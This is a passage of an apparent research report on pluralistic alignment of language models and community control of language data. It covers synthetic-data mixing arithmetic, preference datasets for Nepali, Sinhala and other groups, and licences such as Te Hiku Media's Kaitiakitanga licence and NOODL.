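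Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose two scores for this form:

coverage = real views the model presents / all real views

validity = real views the model presents / all views the model presents

Suppose speakers hold five views about which variety schools should teach, and a model presents three of them plus one that no speaker holds. Its coverage is 60 percent (three of five) and its validity is 75 percent (three of four). If the developers had instead taken their list of views from the teacher model's text, and that text contained the same four views the model presents, both scores would be 100 percent. Han's Korean experiment had a similar flaw when the converter and the scorer shared a list of dialect markers.

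*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* mentions an argument that ordinary alignment already suits Overton pluralism, because long answers usually include several perspectives. But those perspectives may not include the ones a particular community holds. Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible papers on Overton pluralism, and all four dealt with a population as a whole, not with separate countries or smaller groups.

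Steerable pluralism lets a user ask for an answer that reflects the perspective of a certain religion, political tradition or community. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label can lead to stereotypes. The answer has to change in the right direction, and only evidence from people who hold that perspective can show whether it does.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating public opinion or trying out a survey, but less suitable for advice. Someone who asks whether to take in a widowed parent gains little from an answer drawn at random in proportion to poll results. A model that lists the reasonable answers would help more, although it could make a fringe view look as common as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

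### Mixing a 60/40 community with a 95/5 teacher

Suppose 60 percent of a community thinks that adult children should house their ageing parents, and 40 percent disagrees. A teacher model agrees with the majority in 95 percent of its answers. If a is the share of training text that speakers wrote, the minority view's share of the training text is:

minority share = a × 40% + (1 − a) × 5%

With equal parts of each, the minority view makes up 22.5 percent of the text and the majority view 77.5 percent. A model that reproduces its training data faithfully will therefore give the two views in those proportions, although no group of people is divided that way.

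| Text written by speakers | Majority view | Minority view |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 75% | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| 0% | 95% | 5% |

Developers would need about 86 percent authentic text to keep the minority view at 35 percent. If the teacher instead produced the minority view 95 percent of the time, an equal mix of authentic and synthetic text would reverse the balance, reducing the community's majority view to 32.5 percent.

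Developers who know the true split of opinion can correct the mixture by counting each minority text about 2.3 times. They would first have to survey the community and label every text by the opinion it expresses. Even then, most of the added weight would fall on the same few writers, since speakers wrote about 89% of the minority texts. Wu and Bodhwani point out that reweighting can shift probability among existing answers but cannot add a missing one.

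The example assumes that speakers' writing divides 60/40 as the speakers do, but a newspaper's contributors may be older or more educated than its readers. It also assumes that the model reproduces the mixture. Sorensen and colleagues used survey questions and a personality test to compare several models from 2023 and 2024 before and after alignment training. In almost every comparison, the aligned version was further from the human distribution. For Japanese survey answers, the distance for Google's Gemma 7B rose from 0.33 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 means identical. If newer models behave similarly, the minority view could fall below 22.5 percent.

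### Steering toward a view missing from the text

Suppose the 40 percent discuss their view at home but never write about it, and a filter removes the few texts the teacher produced in support of it. Then no training text in the language expresses the view. A user can still ask for it, but the model has to combine opinions it learned in other languages with wording it learned in this one.

If people elsewhere hold the same view, the model may translate their arguments. The result could state the right position but give the wrong reasons for it. A farmer who does not want his parents in the house may worry about who will inherit the land, while the model writes about personal space. If the view or its reasons exist only in that community, the model has nothing to translate and can only guess.

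Preference tuning does not solve this problem, because people can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith. If all the candidate replies are secular, their choices cannot reveal that preference, however many believers take part.

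### Community Alignment and the choice of candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested how serious this problem is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four replies. The researchers had written or edited three of the replies, two to express opposite values and one to balance them. The fourth was a model's default reply.

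The researchers used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security, or "survival", to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. All 21 models tested leaned toward secular and self-expression values in English, and their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

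Random sampling did little to widen the choice of values. When a model wrote four replies to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 percent of cases on average, and survival values in 30 percent. When the researchers instead used a single prompt to request four replies that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

They also tested whether models could learn each set of values from the two kinds of candidates. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates expressed the desired values hardly more often than the original models, while those fine-tuned on diverse candidates won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same AI judge chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so these figures do not show that people would have noticed as large a change.

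The models could evidently produce more perspectives than they did by default, which weakens the claim that a view missing from synthetic text is also missing from the teacher model. A better prompt may be enough to recover views on broad divisions, such as religious versus secular values, but it is less likely to recover the reasons that people in one valley give for a local custom. Some models also moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi, so results in English are an uncertain guide to what a model will write in a smaller language.

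The researchers used the diverse-reply method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see whether opinion split 60/40 or 95/5, a difference that a single majority label would hide. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1 (2026)* notes that standard preference-learning methods may also fail to distinguish a majority from full agreement.

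All five languages in Community Alignment have a great deal of text. The dataset therefore has no preferences in smaller languages, but it is a model for collecting them.

### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that developers can get more variety by using several teacher models. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended English requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on a sample of 100. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers' embeddings.

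Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers used a weaver.

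*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that these results do not establish the claim. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they look unusually alike when compared with answers to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained.

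They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, and the rest used many less common images. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

However that dispute is settled, developers who use synthetic data should measure how much variety each additional teacher model adds, and try asking one teacher for different views before paying for several. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, deliberately different replies from one model were better training data than ordinary replies from 21 models.

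Using AI judges to score synthetic answers creates a further difficulty. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in part of their data, and the scores of AI judges and reward models matched the average human rating less closely where people disagreed. The judges are therefore less reliable on questions that divide people, which matter most for pluralism.

### Preference data for Nepali, Sinhala and whole countries

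Three datasets from 2026 try to represent people whom earlier preference data mostly left out. They differ in how much human disagreement they keep.

*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) starts from 2,148 existing YouTube comments by Nepalis about young people leaving the country, written in a mixture of Nepali and English. Three native speakers independently labelled 300 of the comments for the writer's stance, motive, values and emotion. They judged that 39 percent of these 300 expressed no view on migration.

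Three AI models that had to choose labels for every comment assigned opinions to every one. They also agreed with one another more than the native speakers agreed among themselves (0.72 versus 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). A developer who treated agreement as a sign of quality would have accepted opinions that the writers never expressed. Letting the models answer "none" fixed most of these errors.

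Nyachhyon and colleagues then asked three newer models to write as six different Nepali personas. Native speakers judged that the stance was right in 59 percent of answers, the motive in 75 percent, the values in 69 percent and the emotion in 77 percent. All four were right in 33 percent. The researchers conclude that models struggle to combine traits. But if the four traits were independent, all four would be right in only about 24 percent of answers, so the errors in single traits are enough to explain the 33 percent.

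The models did not do noticeably worse with family- or nation-centred personas than with individualist ones. With 108 answers, the test could detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. This result is still evidence against the idea that steering always fails outside Western values, at least in a language with as much online text as Nepali.

*LKValues* shows how a dataset can make a majority view look unanimous. Its developers surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then used a model to turn news reports into about 150,000 English scenarios, which they translated into Sinhala with Google Translate. Every explanation supports the value it discusses. The training data therefore present a value endorsed by 60 percent of respondents as if everyone endorsed it, and leave out a value endorsed by 45 percent.

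The training raised one small model's accuracy in Sinhala from 49 to 80 percent on the project's own test. But each question has one correct answer, so the test cannot measure whether the model represents disagreement. The project also has no Tamil training data, although Tamil speakers could take the survey in Tamil. The developers acknowledge both the bias toward widely shared positions and the lack of Tamil data.

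In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took survey answers from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In the five countries they checked, the synthetic preferences varied between respondents almost as much as the original survey answers did. Synthetic data can therefore preserve disagreement if each text is based on a real person's answers.

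Training then removed much of the variation between countries. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the five countries, which brought each model's answers 16 to 28 percent closer to that country's average on a different survey. But the models kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. A simpler training method kept 30 percent, so at least part of the loss came from the training method rather than the data. Because the tests used national averages and all the text is in English, the results do not show whether a minority's views within a country would survive training, or translation into a smaller language.

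### One standard or every variety

These projects assume that diversity is worth representing, but speakers may not want the same kind of diversity in their language as in the opinions expressed in it. Basque institutions adopted a unified standard, while many Romansh parents and teachers fought to keep their idioms in the classroom. The practical argument for one strong standard is that a community can concentrate scarce text and money on a single variety that pupils, officials and software can all use.

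The case for serving every variety is strongest where dialect speakers struggle to understand the standard, as many older Breton speakers do.

The mixed feelings of Swabian speakers about their dialect suggest that neither position is shared by a whole community. The same person may also want different things in different situations. A Romansh speaker might accept Rumantsch Grischun in a federal document but not in a child's first reading book.

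Steerable pluralism fits these differences best. A model that matched the distribution of Romansh speakers would answer in Sutsilvan about 3 percent of the time, whoever was asking. An Overton model would give every answer in six varieties. Users need a system that writes in the variety they request, whether that is Sutsilvan or the standard. The default still matters, because many people never change it.

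Datasets can also let developers choose between standard and dialect forms. Zaghouani recommends storing the original spelling, a standardised version and a record of each change, so that developers could train a standard-language tool without losing the dialect text. This works well for spelling but less well for vocabulary and grammar, where a standardised version may amount to a translation. Zaghouani also advises recording reviewers' disagreements as evidence of variation instead of settling them, so that a 60/40 split among reviewers would remain visible in the data.

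### Language, country or smaller groups

To represent different values, developers have to decide whose values to compare. Countries and languages are the obvious units because national surveys already exist and a system can recognise the language someone writes in. Kazemi and colleagues chose languages spoken mainly in one country and avoided Spanish, because Spanish text could reflect the values of many countries.

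Wu and Bodhwani regard both country and language as poor substitutes for culture. Sinhala and Tamil speakers share a country, while Kurdish speakers live in several. Wu and Bodhwani also give an example in which two groups of equal size answer a question 80/20 and 20/80. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still produces the correct 50/50 total.

Smaller units avoid that error but soon run out of people. In a random sample of n people from a community that divides 60/40, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

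margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 1,000 respondents the margin of error is about 3 points, and with 100 it is about 10. PLURAL has 100 respondents for each country. If researchers divided them by sex and four age bands, each group would average 12 or 13 people. The margin for each group would then be about 27 points, so a real 60/40 split could appear as anything from 33/67 to 87/13.

*Pluralis v0.1 (2026)*, a test of safety and cultural appropriateness, divided its 12 Indian annotators into groups of four for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. That is more precise than treating India as one unit. But a random sample of four people from a group in which 10 percent hold a certain view has a 66 percent chance of including no one who holds it.

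Statisticians can stabilise estimates from small samples through partial pooling, which combines a group's answers with those of the larger population. Suppose 9 of 12 respondents in a valley (75 percent) support something that 40 percent of all speakers support. If the valley's answers get a weight of 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 40 = 50.5 percent. This is sensible if the valley's result was a fluke, but if the valley really is different, pooling moves its estimate toward the majority, much as a model with little Sutsilvan text falls back on the standard. Wu and Bodhwani accept the method as long as researchers state its assumptions. They also recommend including questions that different groups answer the same way, since a model that invents differences is stereotyping people.

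Developers can group users one way for language and another way for values. Dialect is a reasonable basis for choosing words and grammar because its speakers share them, but those speakers may not share a religion or a view of family duty. A system could let users choose their dialect and separately say which values matter to them, so that choosing Sutsilvan would not also select a set of opinions.

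Individual settings reduce the need to guess a user's preferences from group membership, but they do not replace research on the community. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can predict one user's preferences well and still fail to represent the range of views in a population. Developers would still have to ask speakers which choices the settings should offer, and collect enough of their writing to make each choice work.

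## Community control of language data

Speakers who contribute writing or recordings may want a say in how developers use them. Data sovereignty is the authority of a people or community over how others collect, use and share data from or about them. For a small language, it can include deciding who trains a model on elders' stories, who profits, and whether a model should write the language at all. Principles, licences and community-run software give speakers some control over their original texts and recordings, but much less over the new text generated by a model trained on them.

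### The CARE principles

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and their supporters, published the CARE principles for Indigenous data. Scientists were then urging one another to make data as easy as possible to find and reuse. The alliance objected that this took no account of who held power over the data or who gained from it. The name stands for four principles:

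- Collective benefit means that the people who supplied the data should gain from its use.
- Authority to control means that they should decide how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility means that users should be able to show how their work supports those people, including their language.
- Ethics means that the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned at the start.

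Zaghouani recommends the CARE principles for dialect communities too, because these communities face similar risks of misrepresentation and loss of control. The principles are not a licence and carry no penalties. A developer who ignores them risks little more than criticism, unless a funder has made compliance a condition of a grant or a community has written them into a contract.

### Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence

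Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has written similar ideas into licence terms. Its software includes Rongo, a pronunciation app, and Papa Reo, an interface that lets other programs use its speech technology. Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure, belonging to the Māori people. The broadcaster links data sovereignty to Māori self-determination and to *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, an article about its own history.

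Te Hiku Media describes itself as the guardian of the data that speakers share. Its *Kaitiakitanga License* covers the data and the tools and models derived from it, and access depends on whether a proposed use fits Māori customs and values. The license states that by simply opening everything, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". According to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and from people committed to helping them revive their languages.

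The terms also limit the broadcaster, Te Hiku Media, which may use recordings from Rongo to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help to revive, preserve or promote Māori.

Te Hiku Media directly restricts the use of machine output by prohibiting any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with Kaituhi, its transcription tool. For example, a developer may not run hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a model on the transcripts. Te Hiku Media could cut off a violator's access to the tool, but only if it noticed the violation.

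A New Zealand government innovation lab has also adopted the licence, with permission from the broadcaster Te Hiku Media, as the default for Māori cultural content. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, staff embed the licence wording in images, reports and videos so that each copy includes the conditions. But a model trained on these reports would not attach the wording to new text it generates.

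### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Te Hiku Media considers requests, whereas the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, sets standing terms that depend on where the user is. The legal scholars who designed it, Okorie and Omino (2025), object in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that standard open licences give every user the same terms although users have very different means. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company may both download a free Kenyan dataset, but only the company has the computing power and staff to turn it quickly into a product.

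Tarkowski (2026) describes the licence's terms in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation. Everyone must credit the creators and share adapted versions under the same licence. Users in developing countries, defined as those the World Bank does not class as high-income, have no further duties. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider has named, such as money, access to computers, training or a part in developing the system.

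The licence does not generally restrict commercial use. A Kenyan company could sell a dictation program trained on a NOODL dataset, and so could a Swiss one after it had provided the benefit.

The only dataset under the licence so far contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work. People who had helped create the dataset met in workshops to discuss how to share it, and chose NOODL themselves. This choice is unusual because African datasets often depend on funders who require creators to give up all their rights. Okorie found that many language technology researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them.

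Some advocates of open data complained that NOODL would fence off a shared resource. Omino replied that communities are willing to share but that openness in its present form harms them. Tarkowski sides with the licence's creators but points out several weaknesses. The benefit-sharing terms need more detail and examples. The licence does not require the provider to consult the community about which benefit to request. It also places no extra duties on China's large AI companies, because China is not a high-income country. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wrote a variant called the Esethu licence, which distinguishes users in Africa from everyone else.

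It is also unclear what a community could do about a breach. Someone would have to find out that a company had used the recordings, prove it and pay for a legal case. Tarkowski notes that benefit-sharing needs continued monitoring, and that the creators hope outreach will prevent some breaches.

| | CARE principles | Kaitiakitanga licence | Nwulite Obodo licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Users whom the people concerned accept | Users whose purpose fits Māori customs and values | Anyone who meets the terms |
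| Main terms | Benefit the people and respect their authority | Stay within the permitted purposes | Give credit and share adaptations; in high-income countries, provide a benefit first |
| After a breach | No penalty unless a contract adds one | Te Hiku Media could withdraw access to its online tools | The provider would have to pursue the user |

### Community-run tools for Romansh and Inuktitut

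A community can also gain control by running the software itself. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, has a translation service that it built with the University of Zurich. Vamvas and colleagues at the university showed, with a student model trained on authentic Romansh, that a small team with good text can compete with a large company. An organisation that runs its own translator can choose which idioms to offer, which one appears first and when to withdraw a faulty model. If it licensed the training text to someone else instead, the licensee would make most of those choices.

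Inuit developers in northern Canada are working on Inuktitut tools for similar reasons. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) describes two projects. Robin Anawak, a researcher in Iqaluit, is building a translation tool for learners. Heritage Lab, in the Nunavik region of Quebec, has developed an Inuktitut translator with community members, who helped ensure its accuracy. According to LEARN Quebec's *The Hello Kwey Podcast 2* (2025), Heritage Lab is a nonprofit with a majority-Indigenous board, it has digitised more than 6,000 pages of cultural material, and the communities own its tools.

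Ali Mehdi, Heritage Lab's senior director, told Baker that ChatGPT answers Inuktitut questions in gibberish because it took Inuit data without consent. Lack of consent and poor output are probably separate problems. A company could get everyone's consent and still have too little good text, while a model trained on excellent text taken without permission could write fluent Inuktitut. Community ownership directly addresses consent, but it improves quality only if speakers also supply and check enough text. Neither account reports test scores for the translator.

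The government of Nunavut, the mainly Inuit territory next to Nunavik, chose to work with Microsoft. Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained its translator on many public documents and that the government hired Inuktitut speakers to check the results. In December 2024 the Government of Nunavut (2024) announced that Microsoft's products could also read Inuktitut aloud. Many people welcomed the translator for its use in health care, at work and within families. Northerners in the AI sector saw a drawback in the government handing its data to a large technology company.

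A later recording project gave speakers more specific terms. The Government of Nunavut offered participants $75 an hour for up to 65 hours. It promised to use their voices only to train a model and not in the public version, so speakers could agree to one use without agreeing to the other. But they had to record in person in Iqaluit, which would have made it harder to include people from distant settlements.

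The Yukon First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun shows how a community might control its use of synthetic language. Only six people still speak its dialect of Northern Tutchone fluently. According to Up Here, the nation plans to have AI propose words for English terms that have no equivalent in the language. Elders will then decide whether the proposals make sense before any are added to the teaching material.

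### Guidelines for synthetic data

Zaghouani's 12 guidelines, published in June 2026, apply the same kind of check to whole datasets. Several of them bear directly on synthetic text:

- Authentic text comes first. Synthetic text may supplement it but never replace it. For a dialect that people seldom write, the authentic part can consist of transcribed speech.
- Every synthetic item carries a label. The label records which model wrote the item, when, and from which prompt. Developers store human and synthetic text separately.
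- Large projects might cap the synthetic share, for instance at 20 percent, and check regularly for unlabelled machine text.
- Developers monitor drift. They compare each release with an earlier one and have experts read random samples, looking for dialect forms that standard ones have replaced.
- Speakers review the result before release. They judge spelling and meaning, and also whether the text suits the situation and the culture.

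Zaghouani also advises developers to retrieve authentic examples before a model writes. For Arabic, he suggests flagging a text if fewer than 60 percent of its dialect markers appear in the retrieved sources. If only five of a Tunisian passage's ten markers appeared in those sources, the passage would go to an expert.

Drift monitoring would have revealed that Gemini's "Sutsilvan" resembled the standard, but the cap would have ruled out even the Romansh method that worked.

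Speaker review is expensive. The Kakugo pipeline produces all its data for a language, including 15,000 translated conversations, for less than $50 in computing. If a speaker needed two minutes to check each conversation, reviewing them all would take 500 hours and cost 37,500 Canadian dollars at the Nunavut recording rate. Checking a random sample of 400 would cost about 1,000 Canadian dollars and estimate the share of faulty conversations to within 5 percentage points, but it would leave most of the faulty ones in the dataset. Zaghouani acknowledges that some teams cannot afford the full procedure and asks richer projects to share their tools.

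The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, published a second framework in July 2026. It describes what a language needs for different kinds of AI as a "minimum viable dataset". *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (CODI, 2026) names three criteria that must be met together: technical readiness, cultural representation and community governance. Under the framework, communities first assess how well AI represents their language. They then choose a goal, identify the data they need for it, and protect their ownership and consent.

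An April 2026 draft gives a better idea of how this might work. Vergnolle (2026), in *MVD Progression Roadmap*, passed on a proposal by Grant McNulty, another member of the working group, for three tiers:

| Tier | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searching in the language, checking spelling and establishing a first presence online |
| 2 | Machine translation, speech recognition and answering questions |
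| 3 | Adapting language models and generating cultural content |

Each tier would set minimum requirements for the amount of data, governance under CARE and cultural quality. A community would compare what it already had with what the tier required to find what was missing. A language with plenty of text but no agreed rules on consent would fall short of a tier even though a developer could build the system. *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026* (Vergnolle, 2026) shows that in late May the group was still debating whether the tiers described a language's current position or set targets for it.

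CODI's framework treats consent and culture as requirements, as well as data quantity. Zaghouani's gives developers more detailed instructions for preventing drift. Neither framework has experimental support yet. Zaghouani proposes pilot studies, and CODI has left practical implementation to its next phase. A simple test would give two teams the same dialect text and budget, have only one follow the guidelines, and compare how much of the dialect each team's model preserved.

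### When a model learns from restricted text

All these arrangements assume that a community can control its language data by controlling particular texts and recordings. Synthetic data weakens that assumption, because restricted text can influence a model that nobody connected with the text controls:

1. An archive lends dialect recordings to a developer, who agrees not to pass them on.
2. The developer trains a model and publishes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.
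3. A second developer downloads the weights and generates a million sentences in the dialect.
4. A third developer finds those sentences online and trains another model on them.

The third developer has never heard the recordings or accepted the archive's terms. The new sentences may not copy any sentence a speaker produced, unless the model has repeated passages from its training data. Copyright generally protects particular works, not a dialect's vocabulary or grammar, so the archive might have no claim against anyone after the first developer.

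The licence for the Korean dialect corpora in Han's experiment, for example, leaves this route open. It allows researchers to release the weights of models trained on the corpora but not to redistribute the data. This is a reasonable compromise for many purposes, since it lets others benefit from the research without giving them people's conversations. But anyone with the weights can use the model to generate new sentences in Jeju dialect.

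Han's results suggest that synthetic text can be a useful substitute for restricted data, since even rule-based synthetic text produced most of the improvement that real data did. A company that could get most of the benefit this way would have less reason to negotiate with the people who hold the recordings.

Synthetic data could also weaken the Nwulite Obodo licence. A company in a high-income country might use cheap synthetic Dholuo speech, like that of DeRenzi and colleagues, to avoid the benefit-sharing duty on the Dholuo dataset without breaching the licence. For now, this threat is limited because training on such speech has had mixed results, and authentic recordings keep their bargaining value as long as they are better than the synthetic substitute.

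Whether synthetic text wrongs a community depends on why the community restricts the use of its language data. If the aim is privacy, synthetic data may be an improvement, since a made-up conversation need not expose a real person's illness or family quarrel. If the aim is to share in the profits, synthetic data can deprive speakers of payment. If the aim is to decide how the language appears in public, a model can defeat that aim without copying any of the community's text, by filling the web with sentences that no speaker would accept.

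Supporters of open data could reply that nobody owns a language's grammar. A student could read every book in a Māori library and then write a new story, and few people would say that the library should control the story. The comparison with a student is weaker for a model that can write more in a week than the community has published in its history. Even so, a community that tried to license every new sentence in its language would also be claiming power over its own writers.

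Communities have several partial remedies. They can extend licence terms to models and their output, as Te Hiku Media has done for Kaituhi. Such terms bind the tool's users but probably not a stranger who later collects the output from a website. Communities can also keep a model on their own server instead of releasing its weights. This lets them limit how much text each user generates and stop a user who seems to be building a dataset. However, they have to maintain the server, and schools without a good connection cannot run the model themselves.

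The most direct remedy is to ask speakers for consent to each use separately. A speaker might let an archive keep a recording and let developers train a program to understand it, but not want any machine to speak like her. A useful consent form would ask about training, the release of model weights and the generation of new text or speech, and would explain that weights cannot be recalled once people have copied them. The form can't stop a company determined to ignore it, but it would keep honest developers from assuming that consent to training also covers generating text or speech.

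### Who speaks for a language community

An individual can consent to a developer's use of her own recording, but it is less obvious who can consent on behalf of a dialect's speakers. Zaghouani notes that speakers of some dialects have organised advocacy groups, while others are scattered and hard to represent. For Arabic, he proposes boards with members from different countries and age groups, and from both cities and rural areas.

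Copyright is a poor guide to who should decide how a community's language data is used. Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, began developing licences for traditional knowledge in 2008. According to its *TK Licenses*, its partners' most pressing concern turned out to be heritage material whose copyright they did not hold. A museum, a missionary society or a linguist's heirs may hold the copyright in recordings of villagers who have no legal right to license them.

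Official language bodies are the easiest for a developer to find, and they often have reasons to favour the standard. They need to address all speakers at once, they produce textbooks and official translations, and their budgets are small. Lia Rumantscha, for example, commissioned the standard Rumantsch Grischun from Heinrich Schmid. A company that consulted only the standard's promoters in 2007 might have concluded that the community wanted its children to learn Rumantsch Grischun, but the parents and teachers who later formed Pro Idioms would have disagreed.

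Language bodies can still be legitimate, and one that promotes a standard for official documents may also support the idioms in schools. The danger is greatest when one organisation decides everything by majority vote. Sutsilvan speakers, for example, would lose any general vote on where to spend money for new recordings. Separate authority over each idiom's text would protect them better, but it would also mean more meetings for very small groups, some of whose members already teach, translate and edit.

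Nunavut's elected government has a strong claim to decide what happens to its own public documents, but its decision does not show what people in Nunavik want, or what an Elder in Nunavut wants done with a family story. Heritage Lab's board represents Indigenous people more directly than a software company does, but an Indigenous majority on its board does not mean that every community whose language the software uses has consented.

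Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, aims to improve AI in under-represented languages for more than 3 billion people over five years. Its members were still working out its governance when they announced it in September 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* argues that such efforts tend to treat inclusion as a matter of coverage and to neglect who controls the result. One alternative, which Pollard also describes, is the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities upload datasets on their own terms.

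### The right to refuse and its cost

A community has little authority over its language data if it cannot refuse to share it. Some communities may refuse because earlier researchers took recordings and never came back, or because certain stories belong to one family or season. One interviewee in Eye on the Arctic's *Inuit innovators turn to AI to revitalize Inuktitut* sees promise in the technology but says that if a community decides against it, "I think we should respect that".

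Refusal can harm some members of a community more than others. CODI's *Global Web* (2026) surveyed organisations that work directly with underserved language communities, and more than half said that the people they serve could not navigate the internet effectively in their own language. Pollard reports an example from Malawi in which a pregnant woman says that her waters have broken, and a translation system might render this in English as saying that she has thrown away water. A bilingual community leader who rejects such technology on principle can still talk to a doctor, but a patient who speaks only the local language may need it.

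Refusing an AI tool in Inuktitut can also harm the language, because young people may turn to English if good tools exist only in English. Statistics Canada found that younger Inuit were less likely to speak Inuktitut very well in 2022 than in 2017, and Anawak thinks AI could help more people learn it. But there is little evidence so far that AI tools produce lasting new speakers, so a community that waits may be giving up less than developers promise.

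If a community refuses to share its text, developers may still build AI for its language. They can generate data from the language's name alone, and much existing text is already in web collections. In Romansh, authentic text kept a student model from confusing the small idioms with the standard. Withholding such text could therefore leave speakers with AI that handles their language worse, but releasing it would reduce their bargaining power.

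A community can release some of its language data and restrict how developers use it. It could allow models that understand its dialect but not ones that write it, which is close to what many speakers of German dialects said they wanted. It could share everyday conversation and keep ceremonial speech private, or license text for one project and see how the developer behaves before agreeing to another.

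Communities could also keep a few hundred translated sentences secret and use them to test commercial models. The Romansh benchmark shows that such a test can reveal which variety a model writes. By publishing the scores but not the sentences, speakers could show that a company's "Inuktitut" was poor, or that its "Romansh" was only the standard variety, without giving the company text to train its next model. The company would then have a reason to ask speakers for better data, and they could set the terms for providing it.

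Outsiders sometimes reject machine-generated text on a community's behalf, as when Wikimedia's Language Committee closed the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Removing bad text can protect a language, but closing a project is easier to defend if speakers had a chance to object and can reopen it later.
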